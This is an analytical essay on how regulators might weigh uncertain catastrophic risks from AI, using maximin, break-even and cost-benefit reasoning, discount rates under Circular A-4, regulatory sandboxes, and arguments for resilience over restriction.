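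Phillips-Robins has a stronger argument about the consequences of giving up on numbers. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic requires a judgement about probability, and the right threshold would differ from case to case. A 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable even if a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory was not. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials who need numbers to set the threshold might as well use them for the whole analysis. That goes too far, because judging that a danger is more than negligible takes much less knowledge than saying whether its probability is 1% or 20%. But the need for a threshold does mean that defenders of maximin cannot claim to do without probabilities altogether.

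Even if uncertainty is real, maximin may not be the right response to it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule hold that under such uncertainty maximin and maximax are equally rational, and that the choice between them is arbitrary. Another possible response is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people who know nothing about the odds treat every possibility as equally likely. Applied to Sunstein's payoffs, it gives the first option an average of 2.5 and the second an average of 4.5, so it favors the second, while maximin favors the first. Sunstein reports some survey evidence that people follow this principle, but he rejects it as arbitrary, since having no reason to think one outcome likelier than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. The result also depends on how someone divides the possibilities. The probability of disaster is one half if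 the possibilities are "disaster" and "no disaster", but two-thirds if they are "war", "plague" and "neither".

Phillips-Robins would have officials improve their estimates instead, since cautious intuitions are subject to the same biases as guesses about probability. This is good advice where evidence is coming in. Sunstein also sees the appeal of waiting, because research can turn uncertainty into risk, but waiting can cause losses too, and officials who want to wait because they know too little can't calculate those losses for the same reason. Phillips-Robins doesn't trust the numbers completely either, and wants agencies to supply a convincing argument in words as well when a case for action rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Elster has a similar doubt about acting on a number merely because someone can produce it.

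### Rare cases and limited budgets

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about probabilities, if only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, a condition he calls bounded uncertainty. He largely accepts this objection, but replies that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them now. Maximin therefore remains available, but only in a small set of cases.

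Even under these conditions, maximin can fail when there is more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possibly catastrophic hazards whose probabilities are unknown. It also faces an equal number of lesser hazards, with probabilities from 1% to 90% and outcomes that range from bad to extremely bad. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes first and may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event that is 90% likely. It could make itself poor without learning whether the dangers it removed were real.

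Taken literally, maximin has even stranger implications. Suppose a society faces 20 equally terrible hazards and can afford to remove ten. The worst possible outcome would be just as bad afterwards, so maximin gives it no reason to remove any of them. Phillips-Robins finds a similar problem with a single danger. No policy can rule out a catastrophic pandemic, so maximin gives officials no basis for choosing between vaccines and better ventilation. They need to know how much each measure reduces the chance of disaster.

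Sunstein's two questions avoid the worst of this, because answering them requires counting what a society gives up by spending everything on one kind of danger. He finds indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a rule for distributing income. Most preferred to raise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, rather than follow Rawls's principle, which puts the worst-off first, or simply seek the highest possible average. Sunstein thinks sensible people would treat catastrophes similarly, protecting themselves against the very worst outcomes and otherwise pursuing gains. The analogy is loose, since a government can guarantee an income more easily than it can guarantee that there will be no pandemic.

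Sunstein's questions favour precaution most clearly when the risk is extinction. In 2004 he conceded that precautions against extinction are unlikely to carry an equally serious risk. That settles how much worse the worst case is, but not what a society loses by avoiding it, and it depends on the precaution being safe. Phillips-Robins points out that missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or might set off the escalation that causes one. If catastrophe is possible with or without the precaution, comparing worst cases may not show which option is better.

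Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He says they would help people sleep at night, and he accepts that some will prove unnecessary. He is much less sure what to do when the measures would cost a great deal, rule out a possible miracle or create uncertain dangers of their own. He thinks no simple rule can settle the hardest cases, and in a note to the essay he describes its closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

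## What changes for AI policy between 1% and 20%

AI may be one of Sunstein's hard cases, in which protection could be expensive and experts disagree widely about the danger. They disagree partly because their estimates measure different things.

### What the estimates measure

The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) is a lecture on the economics of human extinction by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh. It collects several older estimates that Leigh was still relying on in May 2026.

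| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2025: survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | The long run | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI whose goals differ from ours | The coming century | About 10% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2025: figures collected from researchers and industry | Catastrophe once advanced AI exists | None fixed | From zero to 20% or more |

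The medians hide a wide spread. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers surveyed put the chance above 10%.

The last row assumes that someone builds advanced AI. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% in that case, but sees only an even chance that anyone will build it this century, puts the overall risk this century at 10%. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, the risk in the first ten years would be about 1%. The risk from AI is unlikely to be spread so evenly, but two people who quote 1% and 10% may hold the same view if one means the next decade and the other means the century.

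Suppose that two groups of experts do mean the same event over the same period, and one says 1% while the other says 20%.

### The costs at which the gap matters

If a measure costs C and removes a fraction *r* of a risk with probability *p* and loss L, it is worth taking when:

r × p × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

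The disagreement changes the decision only if this break-even probability lies between 1% and 20%.

A catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would cause a loss of about $4,400 trillion if each life is valued at $13 million, an assumed value about twice the EPA's figure of two decades ago. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $4.4 trillion if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, and $88 trillion if it lowered the risk from 20% to 18%.

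| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth taking at 1%? | Worth taking at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.23% | Yes | Yes |
| $20 trillion | 4.5% | No | Yes |
| $100 trillion | 23% | No | No |

On these assumptions, a government needs to settle the disagreement only for measures that cost between $4.4 trillion and $88 trillion. Testing models before release or paying for safety research would cost far less than $4.4 trillion, unless it also delayed AI by years.

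The cost of delay has to include the benefits that people would lose. If a halt to development held up medicines that would have saved 100,000 American lives a year, it would cost $1.3 trillion a year at the same value per life. A halt that cut the risk by a tenth would stop being worth its cost after a little over three years if the risk were 1%, but only after 68 years if it were 20%. (A longer halt might remove more of the risk, which would change both figures.)

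The calculation also assumes that the measure removes the same share of the risk in both cases. If the risk is 20% because AI is very hard to control, the measure might remove a much smaller share. Removing one two-hundredth of a 20% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the same as removing a tenth of a 1% risk. An official who doesn't know how well a measure works may therefore gain little from learning whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

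The larger gain is also less reliable. It amounts to $260,000 for every American, which few could pay, and it relies on a value of a statistical life that comes from studies of much smaller risks. On the other hand, the loss leaves out people outside the United States and people not yet born.

The economist Charles Jones, whose 2025 paper Leigh cites, asked how much of its income a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Some versions of his model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. The main version with selfish preferences gives more than 8%. In the United States, where GDP is roughly $30 trillion, 1% is about $300 billion a year and 8% is about $2.4 trillion. Jones compares these shares with the roughly 4% of GDP that it made sense to spend on limiting deaths from COVID-19.

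Leigh cites Sunstein on Knightian uncertainty and accepts that it makes expected losses harder to calculate, but he keeps cost-benefit analysis because he considers it a disciplined way to weigh so large a loss. He also worries that the estimates may be too low, since they rest on sparse evidence and may omit dangers nobody has thought of. They could also be too high. His better argument for caution is that nobody can learn from an extinction and try again.

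A frightened public might demand much the same AI policy at a 1% risk of catastrophe as at 20%, even where the difference should change the decision. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a $20 fine, the medians were $1 and $18. Sunstein calls this insensitivity to the odds of a frightening outcome "probability neglect". The stakes were small and hypothetical, so the experiment is only suggestive about AI, but extinction is more like the shock than the fine.

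Officials can mistakenly treat a small, uncertain risk of disaster as zero, and Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies do so.

### Break-even analysis and Sunstein's view of AI

If experts can put the probability of AI catastrophe between 1% and 20% but can't narrow it further, they face bounded uncertainty, not pure Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein treats the difference as one of degree. Experts who can narrow the range to between 1.99% and 2% face almost an ordinary risk, while those who can only say it is between 1% and 99% know almost nothing about the probability.

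When the possible outcomes have known bounds, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how likely or how large a harm must be for a measure to be worth its cost. In his 2024 essay he imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure in that range is more likely, but the rule should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The $1 trillion measure in the table also passes, since its break-even probability of 0.23% is below the whole 1% to 20% range.

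The $20 trillion measure breaks even at a probability of 4.5%, so knowing that the probability lies between 1% and 20% doesn't settle whether to adopt it. Officials would have to judge whether the true figure was above or below 4.5%, which is easier than estimating it exactly, but they may still be unable to do it. They could average the two estimates. Equal weights, which Sunstein considers arbitrary, give 10.5%, which would justify the measure. Giving the lower estimate nine times the weight of the higher one produces 2.9%, which would not. A cautious government could instead use the highest estimate, 20%. It would then adopt the $20 trillion measure but still reject the $100 trillion one, whereas strict maximin sets no limit on the cost.

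Sunstein doubts that anyone can even roughly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He says people who derive probabilities from past frequencies cannot answer, and he sees no basis for an answer from those who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He is also wary of assuming that the future will resemble the past, a habit John Maynard Keynes mocked. The fact that earlier inventions did not cause horrific harm is weak evidence that AI won't.

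If Sunstein is right, the range of 1% to 20% may only reflect what two groups of experts believe, and the true probability could lie outside it. Break-even analysis would be less secure but still useful, because an official needs only to be confident that the risk is above 0.23% to justify the $1 trillion measure. That takes some evidence, but far less than estimating the risk does.

In his essay, Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Yet he includes AI among the dangers that can justify strong protective measures. These positions are consistent if the measures preserve most of the gains. AI's worst case is plausibly bad enough to justify maximin, but Sunstein also considers what people give up by avoiding it. They might lose little from safety testing but would probably lose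 a great deal from a long halt.

Other critics go further and reject probabilities for this kind of danger altogether. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, say that we mislead ourselves and others when we describe catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities. They think we can talk about such things only in stories. Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot avoid relying on some estimate. They can at least state it openly, revise it as evidence comes in, and ask how far it would have to move before the decision changed. The $1 trillion measure, for example, would still pass a cost-benefit test if the 1% estimate were four times too high.

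### What American agencies have to count

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. President Biden's administration revised it in November 2023, lowering the discount rate to 2% and explaining when agencies could consider effects on the rest of the world, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (January 2025), President Trump ordered that the revision be revoked and the September 2003 version reinstated. A memorandum of February 12, 2025 carried out the order, and the White House lists no later one on the subject as of July 2026, so the 2003 version is in force.

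The choice of version can matter as much as the choice between 1% and 20%. Under the 2003 version, agencies should use discount rates of 3% and 7%. Suppose the catastrophe in the illustration would come in 30 years and the government pays for protection now.

| Discount rate | Present gain if the risk is 1% | Present gain if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $49 trillion |
| 3% | $1.8 trillion | $36 trillion |
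| 7% | $0.6 trillion | $12 trillion |

At a 7% discount rate, the $20 trillion measure fails even if the risk is 20%, and the $1 trillion measure fails if the risk is 1%. At a rate of 2% or 3%, the results are the same as without discounting.

Counting deaths abroad has the opposite effect. The 2003 version focuses on effects within the United States. If an agency valued all 8 billion people at $13 million each, the break-even probability of the $20 trillion measure would fall from 4.5% to 0.19%, and the measure would pass under either group's estimate. Better forecasts of AI would not settle whose deaths to count, because that is a moral and legal question.

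Phillips-Robins had proposed a different amendment in 2022. At the time, no public analysis of any US regulation had tried to value protection against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Under the amendment, agencies would do ordinary cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risks and add a qualitative argument when the case rests on a tiny probability. Accompanying principles would stop agencies from dismissing a risk only because it fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require each relevant agency to send the White House a yearly plan that gives expert estimates of the risks, describes the uncertainty about them, and proposes ways to reduce them.

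Even if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, most AI rules would reduce it only slightly, so the requirement for an argument in words would still often apply. A rule that removed one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, but on the figures above it would still be worth $4.4 billion. Phillips-Robins thinks officials should become more suspicious as the claimed benefits of a policy grow, because a claim to save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim to save ten. Requiring an argument in words would at least make the agency explain how the rule was supposed to work.

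### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator can also permit a technology on a small scale and learn from the results. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models this choice by comparing two mistakes, blocking a harmless technology and allowing a harmful one. The model depends on a ratio of expected costs:

(chance that it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

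If the ratio is very small, the regulator should block the technology without waiting for more evidence. If it is very large, the regulator should allow it. In between, the best policy is to "wait and monitor". The width of this middle range depends on how well tests distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones.

Suppose that wrongly allowing an AI system would cause 50 times the loss of wrongly blocking it. The ratio of the expected loss from blocking to the expected loss from allowing is then about 2 if the chance of harm is 1%, and 0.08 if it is 20%. If the tests revealed nothing, the regulator should allow the system at 1% and block it at 20%. Now suppose that the tests rate a harmful system as more dangerous than a harmless one about three times in four. By Kaivanto's formula, both ratios then fall in the middle zone, where the decision depends on the test result. At 1% the regulator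 would block the system only after an alarming result, and at 20% it would allow the system only after a very reassuring one. Even moderately good tests would make the decision depend less on the initial estimate.

Kaivanto thinks this reasoning supports regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. Britain's medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for AI used as a medical device. But Kaivanto doesn't think the model can justify sandboxes for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These systems have so many possible uses, including malicious ones, that nobody can credibly say how bad either mistake would be. This is a serious limitation, because the estimates of catastrophic risk mostly concern these systems. Kaivanto also expects interest groups to dispute the inputs. If people don't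 trust the science, each group will apply its own ratio, and some will demand a ban while others demand no restrictions.

### Restriction or resilience

One prominent argument against restricting AI hardly depends on the probability of catastrophe. In May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments need a stronger justification for restricting an activity before any harm has been shown. They argued that the justification should be stronger still if the burden falls on companies that did not directly cause the harm, or if officials bypass the normal democratic process.

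Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on access to AI would achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they say that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to license models, restrict open ones and keep tightening the rules as the technology spread.

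In cost-benefit terms, they argue that *C* is large and *r* is small. If a restriction removed only a thousandth of the risk, the gain in the earlier illustration would be about $0.9 trillion even at 20%, so a restriction costing $1 trillion would fail at both probabilities. A supporter of restrictions would have to show that they remove more of the risk than that, because a higher estimate of the danger would not be enough.

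Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to make society more resilient. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, to pay outside experts who report flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. Such measures also protect against attacks that don't involve AI, so they may be worth their cost even if the risk from AI is well below 1%. But they need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on all of this. They also accept that milder interventions, such as evaluating models before release, could give defenders time to prepare.

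Their essay is about misuse, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has much less on AI systems that escape human control, which account for Ord's 10% and much of the worry behind the other estimates. Better screening and stronger computer security might make it harder for such a system to do damage, but resilience also depends on being able to recover, which is impossible after extinction.
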